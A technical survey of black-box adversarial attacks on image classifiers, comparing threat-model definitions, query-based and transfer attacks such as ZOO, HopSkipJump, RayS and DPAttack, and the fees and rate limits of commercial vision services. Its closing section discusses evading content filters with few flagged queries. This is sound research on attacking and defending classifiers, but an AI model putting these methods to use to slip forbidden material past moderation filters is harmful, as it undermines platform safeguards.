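*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), the later version of the MetaMind paper, defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only the label for each input and knows nothing about the target's architecture or training data. Papernot and colleagues chose labels because real attackers have access to them more often than to probabilities. Chen and colleagues let their black-box attacker query the target freely and see a confidence score for every class. Ilyas and colleagues (2018) also start from the full list of probabilities and treat anything less as a further restriction, so the 2016 paper's standard attacker, who sees a single label, is their most restricted case.

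Liu and colleagues define the term by what the attacker doesn't know. In their Clarifai test, this covered the model, the training process, the training data and even the set of labels. They object that the targets in the earlier MetaMind, Amazon and Google tests were only partly black boxes, because the attacker controlled the training and test sets. This is true of the researchers who ran those tests, since they had uploaded the training data, but less so of the attacker they simulated, who could start from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad. With those digits, the transfer rate was only about five percentage points lower than with seeds from MNIST. However, the digits the attacker then altered all came from the MNIST test set, so the experiment only tested attacks on the kind of data the target was trained on.

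Brendel and colleagues use "black-box" loosely, for any system with hidden internals, and rely on the names of their four attack classes to be precise. They do specify that their own attacker must be able to see the target's decision for arbitrary inputs and must know at least one altered version of the image, however different from the original, that the target misclassifies.

Chen and colleagues noticed that the meaning of "black-box" varied from paper to paper and proposed "no-box" for the hardest case, in which the attacker has ordinary labeled images but cannot query the target. The Clarifai transfer test nearly fits this description, since Liu and colleagues sent the service finished images and didn't use its answers to improve them. Yet Chen and colleagues cite that test as an example of what an attacker can do with queries. Ilyas and colleagues define black-box access as query access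 and write that the test's threat model matches their definition, although they also note that the attack needs no queries. Both groups apparently counted the test as black-box because the model was secret, regardless of their own definitions.

### What each attack takes for granted

The table compares what the main attacks need besides a target model with hidden weights. "NES attacks" refers to the three versions Ilyas and colleagues tested.

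| | Surrogate trained on labels | Ready-made surrogates | ZOO | Boundary Attack | NES attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to each query | Label | No queries | Score for every class | Label | All scores, top-k scores or ranked labels |
| Set of possible labels | Needed to build the surrogate | Only the surrogates' own | Needed | Not needed | Only the target label |
| Input size and preprocessing | Known | Only the surrogates' own | Known | Known in local tests | Known in local tests |
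| Data like the target's training data | 100 to 1,000 seed images | Needed to train the surrogates | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Pretrained model for a similar task | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Image of the target class | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | For targeted attacks | Unless all scores are visible |
| Queries | Thousands, once | None | Up to millions per image | Thousands to a million per image | Thousands to millions per image |
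| Target that stays the same and ignores its query records | Until the last image is used | Only until the images are used | Throughout each attack | Throughout each attack | Throughout each attack |

No attack has the lowest requirement in every row. The Boundary Attack needs no training data or scores, but it needs a target that will answer many queries. An attacker with ready-made surrogates can avoid queries entirely, provided someone has already trained those models on similar images.

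Some assumptions about the attacker matter more than the papers suggest. Papernot and colleagues' attack needs a few images of the kind the target normally handles, although their abstract says the attacker has no knowledge of the model or its training data. When they tried to train surrogates on random noise labelled by the target, the surrogates didn't learn, and they suspected that noise is too unlike the target's usual inputs. Suitable images are easy to get for digits, but could be much harder to get for a task such as medical diagnosis, where the attacker may have no examples.

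Knowing the target's architecture also helped. Papernot and colleagues compared nine surrogate architectures on a target they trained themselves. At a perturbation of 0.4, the transfer rate was 75.74% for the surrogate with the target's architecture and between 43.48% and 65.95% for the other eight. They concluded that the choice of architecture has a limited impact, but matching the target's architecture raised the transfer rate by about 10 to 32 percentage points.

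The ZOO paper assumes that the attacker sees a score for every class, but its untargeted attack needs only the top two scores. The loss compares the correct class with the highest-scoring other class, and these are the top two until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack needs more, since a list of the top few classes would have left out the target, "grand piano", in the paper's test on an image of a bagel.

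The row on input size doesn't account for a commercial service that may resize each upload before it reaches the network. Chen and colleagues excluded ImageNet photographs smaller than 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Inception-v3 takes, and their attack changes the values that enter the network. Suppose a service accepts a 598-by-598 photograph and averages each block of four pixels into one. An attacker who doesn't know this has 1,072,812 values to test instead of 268,203, and each has only a quarter of the effect. Estimating one full gradient then takes about 2.1 million queries instead of 536,406.

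Preprocessing can make the size of a perturbation ambiguous. In the traffic-sign test, Papernot and colleagues subtracted the mean from the images and divided by the standard deviation before training the target. If they also measured the perturbation of 0.3 on this scale, it was 0.3 standard deviations. The standard deviation of values between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the change would be at most 0.15 of the brightness range instead of 0.3.

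### How often surrogate and target shared their training data

A transfer attack needs no queries, but in most of the tests on large photographs the surrogate was trained on the same images as the target. The five networks that Liu et al. compared were all trained on ImageNet, as were those in the later work on momentum and input transformations. Tests on small images varied. In their companion paper, Papernot et al. used shared training data when comparing different families of model, but separate data when comparing models within a family. Szegedy et al. and Demontis et al. also used separate data in some or all of their tests.

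The 2013 MNIST experiment gives the clearest evidence of how much shared training data affects transfer. With the larger perturbations, networks trained on the same images misclassified almost all of each other's adversarial examples, while networks trained on different halves of the data misclassified at most 50%. These networks were small, and the gap may be narrower on ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues sent Clarifai the same targeted images they had tested on ImageNet networks, which allows a rough comparison. Images computed on every network except ResNet-152 received the chosen label from ResNet-152 38% of the time. At Clarifai, 18% received a label close to the chosen one, an easier standard. Clarifai may have differed from the surrogates in its data, architecture and labels, so the drop can't be attributed to the data alone. The drop still suggests that tests between ImageNet networks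 overstate how well an attack will work on an unfamiliar service.

Sharing data can be realistic, since a company may well train on a public collection. But the attacker then has a good idea of the training data, which most definitions of "black-box" rule out. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) more accurately describes an attacker who knows the training data but not the learning algorithm as having "limited knowledge", and it places experiments on transfer between algorithms in this category.

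### Changes smaller than a grey level

Another unstated assumption is that the target model accepts finer pixel values than ordinary image files can store. These files store whole grey levels, which are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate a slope, ZOO raises and lowers a pixel value by $h = 0.0001$, about one-fortieth of a level.

ZOO, as published, would fail for an attacker who has to upload ordinary image files. Suppose a value in the original photograph is 120. The attacker's two test images have values of 120.0255 and 119.9745, and both round to 120 when the attacker saves them. The target receives the same file twice and returns the same scores, so the estimated slope is zero. This happens at every pixel, so the attack never moves away from the original. Chen and colleagues avoided this because they ran the networks on their own computers and passed them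 unrounded numbers. They discuss the numerical accuracy of their estimates but not the rounding of image files.

The scores also have to be precise, because in the cat example the gap between the cat and dog logits would change by only about a millionth between the two queries. Setting $h$ to one full grey level would help with both problems, since the two files would differ and the change in the scores would be about 39 times larger. The error from curvature grows with $h^2$, so it would be about 1,500 times larger, but it started out tiny and an attack mostly needs the slopes' signs. ZOO might therefore work nearly as well with the larger step, but Chen and colleagues used 0.0001 in all their experiments.

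Rounding can also spoil the finished image, as Carlini and Wagner stressed in 2016. Their white-box attack searches without restricting pixel values to whole levels, then rounds the result. If the rounded image no longer works, they change one pixel value at a time until it does, and this repair never failed in their tests. They report success rates only for rounded images. They note that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at a perturbation of 0.1, about 25 levels, but that their own perturbations are small enough for rounding to matter.

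*Walking on the Edge* (2019) found the same pattern. Rounding made almost no difference when perturbations were large, but it lowered the success rates of some white-box attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, when they were small. Such attacks stop just past the decision boundary, and rounding can push the image back across it. ZOO's bagel image looks vulnerable to this because "grand piano" scored barely higher than "bagel", even though the image's average change of about 1.7 levels was well above the typical rounding error of 0.3.

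Not every paper was as careful about rounding as Carlini and Wagner's. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) observes that many papers round before measuring the perturbation, but some don't mention rounding. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2024, when *DMS* proposed using the model's gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. A black-box attacker would have to use a surrogate's gradient instead.

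At least one test of query attacks is more reassuring. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) follows the set-up of SimBA, a score-based attack that allowed any pixel value between 0 and 1. Rounding the image to whole levels after every update only slightly increased the number of queries and the perturbation size. But SimBA's step size in these experiments was 0.2, or 2,000 times ZOO's $h$. The result suggests that an attack with large steps can work with the whole levels stored in image files. It doesn't show whether ZOO can, or the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which uses noise of a quarter of a level.

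### Finer descriptions of what the attacker knows

Researchers in computer security had long broken an attacker's knowledge into parts. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists five components, including the training set and the learning algorithm. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, uses four: the training data $\mathcal{D}$, the features $\mathcal{X}$ the model uses, the learning algorithm $f$ and the trained weights $w$. A hat over a symbol marks a component the attacker has to guess or approximate.

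| Attacker | Data, features, algorithm, weights |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | $\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w$ |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (gray-box) | $\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w}$ |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (gray-box) | $\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w}$ |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | $\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w}$ |

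Biggio and Roli qualify the last row by noting that an attacker always knows the classifier's task, and so roughly what data it learned from. The attacker also needs some idea of the features. For example, some malware detectors run a program and monitor its behavior. Adding code that never executes has no effect on such a detector, so an attacker who doesn't know this may waste every query.

Biggio and Roli point out that an image classifier's features are the pixels. If so, the hat over $\mathcal{X}$ disappears and the last row becomes identical to the one above it. In their notation, a "zero-knowledge" attack on an image classifier is therefore a gray-box attack with a surrogate learner.

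Papers used "gray-box" no more consistently than "black-box". *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) uses it for any attacker with some knowledge of the model. *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on detecting adversarial images, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has the architecture and all the weights but doesn't know that a defence is in place. It also calls this attacker "zero-knowledge", a term that another paper uses for an attacker who has none of the weights.

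Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in the technical report *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, blame such inconsistencies on the lack of a common threat model. One paper's black-box attacker, they note, knows every feature the model uses, while another's has only the raw data. They propose four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm.
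- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Biggio and Roli's list of what an attacker knows has no counterpart to leverage, since they treat limits on changing the input separately. These limits matter little for a digital photograph, where the attacker can alter any pixel, but a great deal for malware. In the 2013 PDF experiment, for instance, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them.

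A commercial malware detector may have a publicly known architecture, private training data, and a mix of known and secret features. Neither "black-box" nor "white-box" accurately describes an attacker on this system. Suciu and colleagues add that security companies often rely on secret features rather than secret algorithms, whereas studies of transfer usually vary the algorithm.

Suciu and colleagues also use the four dimensions to audit earlier papers, checking for each dimension whether the paper states a limit on the attacker and whether it tests the attack under that limit. Carlini and Wagner's paper, for example, states that the attacker needs complete knowledge of the model, but it also tests transfer to a model with unknown parameters. Knowledge of the training set is irrelevant because the attack doesn't use it. The paper doesn't discuss knowledge of the features, so Suciu and colleagues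 count that as an implicit assumption.

Neither scheme replaces the division into score-based and decision-based attacks. Biggio and Roli put attacks that use labels and attacks that use confidence scores in the same zero-knowledge row. Suciu and colleagues treat a limit on queries as a separate budget constraint, and none of their four dimensions covers what a query returns. A full description of an attack should include both what the attacker knows beforehand, which the security schemes cover, and what the attacker learns during the attack, which the terms "score-based" and "decision-based" cover.

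### The case for idealized access

The simplifications let researchers study one obstacle at a time. ZOO minimizes essentially the same loss as Carlini and Wagner's attack, so running both on one network shows what an attacker loses by having to estimate the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues kept the network and the perturbation limit fixed while they reduced the output from all probabilities to a single label. Brendel and colleagues withheld Clarifai's scores to find out whether labels were enough for an attack. If these experiments had also included image compression, an unknown label set and a limit on requests, nobody could have told which obstacle caused a failure.

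Assumptions that favor the attacker can also bound what weaker attackers can do. Biggio and Roli recommend testing a system against an attacker with perfect knowledge because this worst case gives an empirical upper limit on the damage. Similarly, an attack that fails with a million queries will also fail when limited to a thousand.

But an attack that succeeds with a million queries may be useless to someone who can send only a thousand. Suciu and colleagues warn that overestimating the attacker gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real applications. The bound is therefore more useful to a developer testing a defence than to a researcher who wants to show that deployed systems are in danger, as most attack papers of this period claimed.

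Even for the developer, the limit holds only for the attack the developer ran. In one 2016 test of adversarial training, a single gradient step fooled the target more often when the attacker computed it on a surrogate model than with the target's own weights.

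## How the number of queries fell, 2018 to 2026

The targeted attacks that Ilyas and colleagues ran on Inception-v3 in 2018 took a median of 11,550 queries with full scores and 2.7 million with labels alone. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, a label-only attack called DPAttack fooled ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, on 55% of photographs with at most 50 queries each. Comparing the two results overstates the progress, because DPAttack was untargeted, which is much easier. But attacks with the same goal also came to need far fewer queries, mainly because attackers searched among fewer directions and made better use of earlier answers.

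### Reusing old gradients

The NES attack of 2018 estimates each gradient from scratch, using 50 queries to take one small step and then discarding the estimate. *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, argues that this wastes information. The image barely changes between steps, so the gradient changes little, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. The paper calls such information a prior. It combines priors with new queries using a method for bandit problems, in which a player learns from the reward for each choice.

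The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. Each round, they draw a random direction $u$ and send two images, one shifted along $v + \tau u$ and one along $v - \tau u$. The guess then moves toward the version that raised the loss $L$ more. In its simplest form, the update is

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\big[L(x + h(v + \tau u)) - L(x + h(v - \tau u))\big]\,u,$$

where $h$, $\tau$ and $\eta$ are small constants. The attacker moves the image one step according to $v$ and carries $v$ into the next round, so each step takes two queries instead of 50.

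Because nearby pixels tend to be similar, the attacker stores $v$ on a coarse grid and enlarges it to full size, much as ZOO did with its noise image. A 50-by-50 grid in three colours has 7,500 values, compared with 268,203 for an Inception-v3 input. With the same number of random directions, the estimate's cosine with the coarse gradient is about six times the cosine that a full-size estimate would have with the full gradient. The grid therefore helps as long as the cosine between the coarse and full gradients is more than about one-sixth.

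The bandit attack failed on 4.6% of images in the untargeted Inception-v3 test where NES had failed on 22.2%, under the same limits of 10,000 queries and an L-infinity perturbation of 0.05. Its successful attacks averaged 1,117 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES. This comparison understates the improvement because the bandit average includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES also succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 703 queries.

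*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* found that the signs of the steepest 2% of slopes change at almost every pixel in convolutional networks, and about every two pixels in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. A coarse guess cannot follow such changes, so it presumably works by getting many of the gentler slopes right.

### Random squares

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2019, uses scores without estimating a gradient. The attacker tracks only the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, much as in ZOO's untargeted attack. Under an L-infinity limit $\epsilon$, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Each later query tests a change to one square at a random position. For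 each colour channel, the attacker shifts the original image's values throughout the square by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The attacker keeps the change if the margin falls and undoes it otherwise.

If the loss gradient has mostly the same sign across one channel of a square, a single query has an even chance of moving most of the pixel values there in the right direction. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, report that square changes have a particularly strong effect on convolutional networks. Square Attack also uses the whole perturbation budget from the first query, whereas a gradient attack reaches it in small steps.

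Under the same limits as in the bandit tests, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images on Inception-v3 and averaged 197 queries, with a median of 24. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the initial random stripes were enough to fool the network on at least half the images. Part of the fall in query counts therefore reflects how easy the standard untargeted test is. The squares do more than add noise, though. Mahmood and Rathbun report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded about as often as projected gradient descent with full access to the target.

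### Turning a label into a distance

A label gives the attacker no margin to watch. Cheng and colleagues solved this in 2018 by measuring how far the boundary is in a given direction. For a direction $\theta$ from the original image $x$, they define

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{ r > 0 : C\Big(x + r\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\Big) \neq y \Big\}.$$

$g$ usually changes smoothly with the direction, even though the label changes abruptly, so the attacker can minimize $g$ with the zeroth-order methods used in score-based attacks.

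The attacker finds $g$ by bisection. Suppose the image has the correct label at distance 0 and a wrong one at distance 8. The attacker queries the midpoint, at distance 4. If the label there is wrong, a boundary lies between 0 and 4; if it is correct, one lies between 4 and 8. Each query halves the interval, so locating a boundary to within 0.01 takes ten queries, which narrow the interval to 8/1,024, or about 0.008. If the ray crosses the boundary several times, bisection may not find the nearest crossing.

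In the earlier Boundary Attack example, the attacker at (3, 4) could not tell from labels which way to step, but it can tell by comparing distances to the boundary. The boundary was the line where the first coordinate is 1, so it lies 1.67 from the original in the direction of (3, 4). Turning that direction five degrees toward (1, 0) reduces the distance to 1.50, while turning it five degrees the other way increases it to 1.89.

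But each comparison requires a bisection, and small turns require a precise one. A turn of a tenth of a degree changes the distance by only 0.004, which ten queries would not resolve. In Sign-OPT, Cheng and colleagues' successor to this attack, the attacker checks only whether a turn shortens the distance. This takes one query, in the new direction at the old distance, instead of ten or more. If the label is wrong, the boundary is now closer; otherwise it is farther away.

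Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula that shows how little this loses. If the attacker learns only the signs of the slopes along $q$ random perpendicular directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, the estimated gradient's expected squared cosine with the true one is

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\Big).$$

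With exact slopes it would be $q/d$. For 200 directions and a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the typical cosine is about 0.029 with signs and 0.036 with exact slopes. An attacker who sees only signs needs about 1.6 times as many directions to get an equally good estimate, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' use of noisy copies multiplied the number of queries by about 50.

### Finding the slope of the boundary

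HopSkipJump (2019), by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, also gets a useful direction from single labels. The attacker starts with a misclassified image and bisects between it and the original to reach the boundary. They then send many copies of this boundary image, each with a small random change $u_b$, and record $\phi_b = +1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct. With $\bar\phi$ for the average of these answers, the estimate of the boundary's normal is proportional to

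$$\sum_b (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\,u_b.$$

Near a flat boundary, about half the copies fall on each side. The attacker adds up the changes, counting those that lead into the misclassified region as positive and the others as negative, so the sum points into that region. The attacker then steps in that direction and bisects toward the original again, usually ending closer to it than before. Every label contributes to the next direction, unlike in the Boundary Attack.

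In Xu and colleagues' untargeted tests on Inception-v4, the average L2 size of HopSkipJump's perturbations fell from 44.5 after 2,000 queries to 11.7 after 10,000, or from an RMSD of about 22 grey levels to about 6.

### Searching among signs

RayS (2020), by Chen and Gu, uses no gradient. Strong attacks under an L-infinity limit tend to move every pixel up or down by the full amount, so RayS considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. It begins with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image, and uses binary search to find the distance to the decision boundary.

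The attacker then flips the signs in half of the image and keeps the flip if this brings the boundary closer. They repeat this with the other half, then each quarter, each eighth and so on. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, but the first seven levels of this search contain only 254 blocks. Like Square Attack, RayS relies on the best signs being similar across a block. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* proves, under regularity assumptions, that the search approaches the direction of the fast gradient sign method, with an error that depends on how often the attacker picks a poor block.

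ADBA, a later attack, saves queries by comparing two flips without measuring either distance exactly. The attacker tests both at the current best distance. If only one still gives a wrong label, the attacker keeps that flip after two queries. If both do, the attacker shortens the distance until only one does.

### The BlackboxBench comparison

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) puts 13 decision-based and 16 score-based attacks into a common codebase. For ImageNet, they tested every attack on 1,000 images, one from each class, with targeted and untargeted goals and under both the L2 and L-infinity norms. Their summary covers ResNet-50.

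Among random-search attacks, Square Attack was the best score-based method and RayS the best decision-based one. SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient, was the best of the score-based attacks that estimate gradients. The best attacks overall, MCG (score-based) and CISA (decision-based), also use a surrogate model. In untargeted L-infinity tests of decision-based attacks, random search needed visibly fewer queries than gradient estimation. Despite a proof of convergence, Cheng and colleagues' original attack and Sign-OPT still produced large perturbations after many queries.

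Progress was uneven. Zheng and colleagues found that label-only attacks improved from 2017 to 2022, but most score-based attacks before 2022 either raised the success rate or lowered the number of queries, not both. Success rates also depended heavily on the perturbation limit. No score-based attack they tested succeeded on more than 31% of images at a limit of 1/255, but at 32/255 every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%.

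The rankings stayed the same on five random selections of 1,000 photographs, so they don't depend on which photographs were chosen. They may depend on the norm, however, because Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, even those designed for only one. ResNet-50 is also easier to attack than the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, against which most attacks required more queries relative to their success rate.

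### Label-only attacks of 2025 and 2026

DPAttack improves on RayS mainly by choosing a better starting direction. RayS starts by brightening every pixel equally, which on ResNet-50 reaches the decision boundary at an average L-infinity distance of 0.518, about ten times the usual limit of 0.05. DPAttack measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies within the photograph, generates a random pattern with the same mix of frequencies, and keeps only the sign of each value. This pattern reaches the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, and making it takes no queries. The attacker then flips whole runs of equal signs (a photograph has about 6,000 to 20,000) instead of equal-sized blocks of the image.

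*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* compares untargeted versions of these attacks against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The table gives the share of photographs fooled within each query budget. The last column includes only successful attacks.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Median queries, 5,000 budget |
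|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 149 |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 263 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 102 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 39 |

The advantage is largest for small budgets, as one would expect from a better start. The paper's explanation for that start is less convincing. The paper argues that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs, and it reports a correlation of 0.81 for the brightness channel of one vision transformer. For ResNet-50, the network in the table, the same correlation is only 0.03, so the pattern may work there for another reason.

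DPAttack's lead over RayS also shrinks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack fooled the network on 48.5% of images and RayS on 44.5%.

Xu and colleagues returned to the distance $g$ and added momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the slope slightly ahead of the current direction, where accumulated momentum is carrying the search. They prove that an idealized version converges faster than Sign-OPT if $g$ is smooth and convex, conditions that may not hold for a deep network. The table gives the average L2 perturbation for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Inception-v4 takes 299-by-299 images and Swin, a vision transformer, takes 224-by-224 images, so their figures are on slightly different scales.

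| Attack | Inception-v4, any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Swin, any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, chosen label, 20,000 queries | Swin, chosen label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.7 | 10.6 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.8 | 9.9 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| QEBA | 3.7 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.3 | 7.2 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT, small search space | 3.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 3.8 |

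In the last row, the attacker draws random directions from a 56-by-56 grid with three colour channels. On Inception-v4, most of the improvement comes from searching this smaller space. With momentum alone, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT in the untargeted test. The best method in that test was QEBA, a 2020 version of HopSkipJump that also searches a smaller space. Momentum helped more on Swin and in targeted attacks.

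The targeted results are the clearest sign of progress since 2018. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, the average L2 perturbation is 7.4, an RMSD of under four grey levels. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack needed millions of queries to stay within about 13 levels at every pixel. The tasks differ because the L2 norm permits larger changes at a few pixels, but this is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in queries.

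Targeted attacks remain harder under an L-infinity limit. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested RayS as a targeted attack on DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network. Even with a limit of 0.2, or 51 grey levels, RayS succeeded on none of 1,000 photographs within 5,000 queries. Brightening an image may cause the network to misclassify it, but seldom as the class the attacker wants.

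Their own attack subtracts the original image from a photograph of the target class and keeps only the sign of each difference. This discards the size of the differences, so the resulting direction often misses the target class. On ImageNet, only 10% of such directions reached the target class at any distance, compared with 39% on CIFAR-10. The attacker therefore makes many variants of the target photograph by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise to it, and tests each variant's direction with one query. The first direction that works becomes the starting point for RayS's search.

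GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of the ImageNet photographs within 5,000 queries, only slightly more than HopSkipJump's 35.5%. With 30 photographs of the target class instead of one, it reached 77.4%. Finding a starting direction was evidently a large part of the problem, and an attacker can partly solve it by collecting more photographs instead of sending more queries.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

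New attack papers often leave out other leading methods, as Mahmood and Rathbun complain, so readers compare numbers from different papers. Whether an attack is targeted can affect the results more than any improvement in method. RayS succeeded on every photograph in the untargeted ResNet-50 test and on none in the targeted DenseNet-121 test, although the targeted test allowed perturbations four times as large.

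Most papers also average queries over successful attacks only, which can make a weak attack look efficient. On CIFAR-10, with targeted attacks and a limit of 0.03, Yuan and colleagues report similar averages for RayS (1,664 queries) and GuidedRay (1,628), but RayS succeeded on only 38.9% of images and GuidedRay on 81.0%. Counting each failure as the full 5,000 queries raises the averages to about 3,700 and 2,270. HopSkipJump similarly has a lower median than RayS in the ResNet-50 table, but only because it failed on four-fifths of the photographs.

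A larger query budget can raise the average number of queries used by the same attack. Against a large CLIP model, which matches images with text, ADBA's successful attacks averaged 156 queries under a budget of 500 and 2,426 under a budget of 40,000. The larger budget let ADBA succeed on harder images that needed more than 500 queries, which raised its success rate from 49.5% to 99.5%.

Hard images also raise the mean well above the median. With the 40,000-query budget, DPAttack fooled the CLIP model on every image, with a median of 103 queries and a mean of 1,555. The median describes a typical image, but the total number of queries needed to attack every image depends on the mean.

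The same attack can give puzzlingly different results in different tests. HopSkipJump hardly improved between 200 and 5,000 queries in the ResNet-50 test, yet in Yuan and colleagues' harder, targeted test on CIFAR-10, its success rate rose from 3.5% at 500 queries to 51.8% at 5,000. The datasets differ, but such a small improvement is odd for an attack that keeps shrinking its perturbation, and the settings may partly explain it.

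Papers on attacks that minimize the perturbation include every image in the average, so they don't leave out failures. But their results give a query count only once someone sets a threshold for how small the perturbation must be. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful below an RMSD of about eight grey levels. On Inception-v4, HopSkipJump's average perturbation falls below that threshold between 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and ARS-OPT's, in the small search space, between 2,000 and 4,000. With a threshold of four levels, ARS-OPT would need between 4,000 and 6,000 queries, and HopSkipJump would not reach it within 10,000.

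## What a query costs the attacker

The number of queries matters only if each one is a burden to the attacker. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2018 that queries take money and time, since commercial services charge fees, respond slowly and limit how fast a customer can send requests. Many queries can also expose the attacker. Juuti and colleagues' *PRADA*, from the same year, monitored queries for signs that a customer was copying the model.

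### Fees and waiting time

Ilyas and colleagues give the example of Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. A year later, Google Cloud Vision charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and accepted up to 1,800 a minute, according to *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). The table applies these terms to the median query counts of the three attacks on Inception-v3, ignoring any free allowance.

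| What each query returned | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's 2018 price | Cost at Google's 2019 price | Shortest time at Google's 2019 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 probabilities | 11,550 | $28 | $17 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its probability | 49,624 | $119 | $74 | 28 minutes |
| Top label | 2.7 million | $6,480 | $4,050 | 25 hours |

Only the label-only attack can be expensive, depending on the service's price. It would cost $270 at the 10 cents per 1,000 queries that Hayes and Danezis paid Amazon. Fees also matter less now that attacks need fewer queries. The 20,000 queries that Xu and colleagues allowed for each targeted attack would have cost $30 at Google's 2019 price.

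Two attacks with the same query count can take very different amounts of time, depending on how many queries the attacker can send at once. If each answer takes half a second, an attacker who waits for every answer before sending the next query needs almost 16 days for 2.7 million queries. The label-only attack uses 2,500 queries for each gradient estimate, and none of these depends on the others' answers. If the attacker sends each batch together, there are only about 1,080 rounds, which take nine minutes, and the rate limit becomes the main obstacle. The Boundary Attack can send fewer queries together, because each accepted step changes the image from which the next one starts.

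### Queries that a content filter flags

A flat fee makes all queries equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that this is unrealistic for systems that look for forbidden material. Someone who uploads harmless photographs to a social network attracts no attention, but each upload that the filter blocks may count toward a suspension. They call a query flagged if the target model assigns it to a forbidden class, whatever the picture really shows, and they measure the cost of an attack as

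$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of flagged queries, $c_0$ is the base cost of each query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each flagged query.

A flagged query may cost the attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, according to a rough guess based on platforms' published rules. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, yet let users put 1,000 photographs in a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. The guess is rough because platforms reveal little about their filters and may not treat every blocked upload as a violation.

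Debenedetti and colleagues then counted flagged queries in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, treating each photograph's original class as the forbidden one. They recorded the median number of queries needed to reach a median perturbation of 10 in the L2 norm or 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. OPT is their name for Cheng and colleagues' 2018 attack. The last two columns show results for versions they redesigned to avoid flagged queries, calculated from ratios they report.

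| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Total, redesigned | Flagged, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 1.1 million | 610 |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 520,000 | 840 |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | – | – |
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 1.7 million | 686 |
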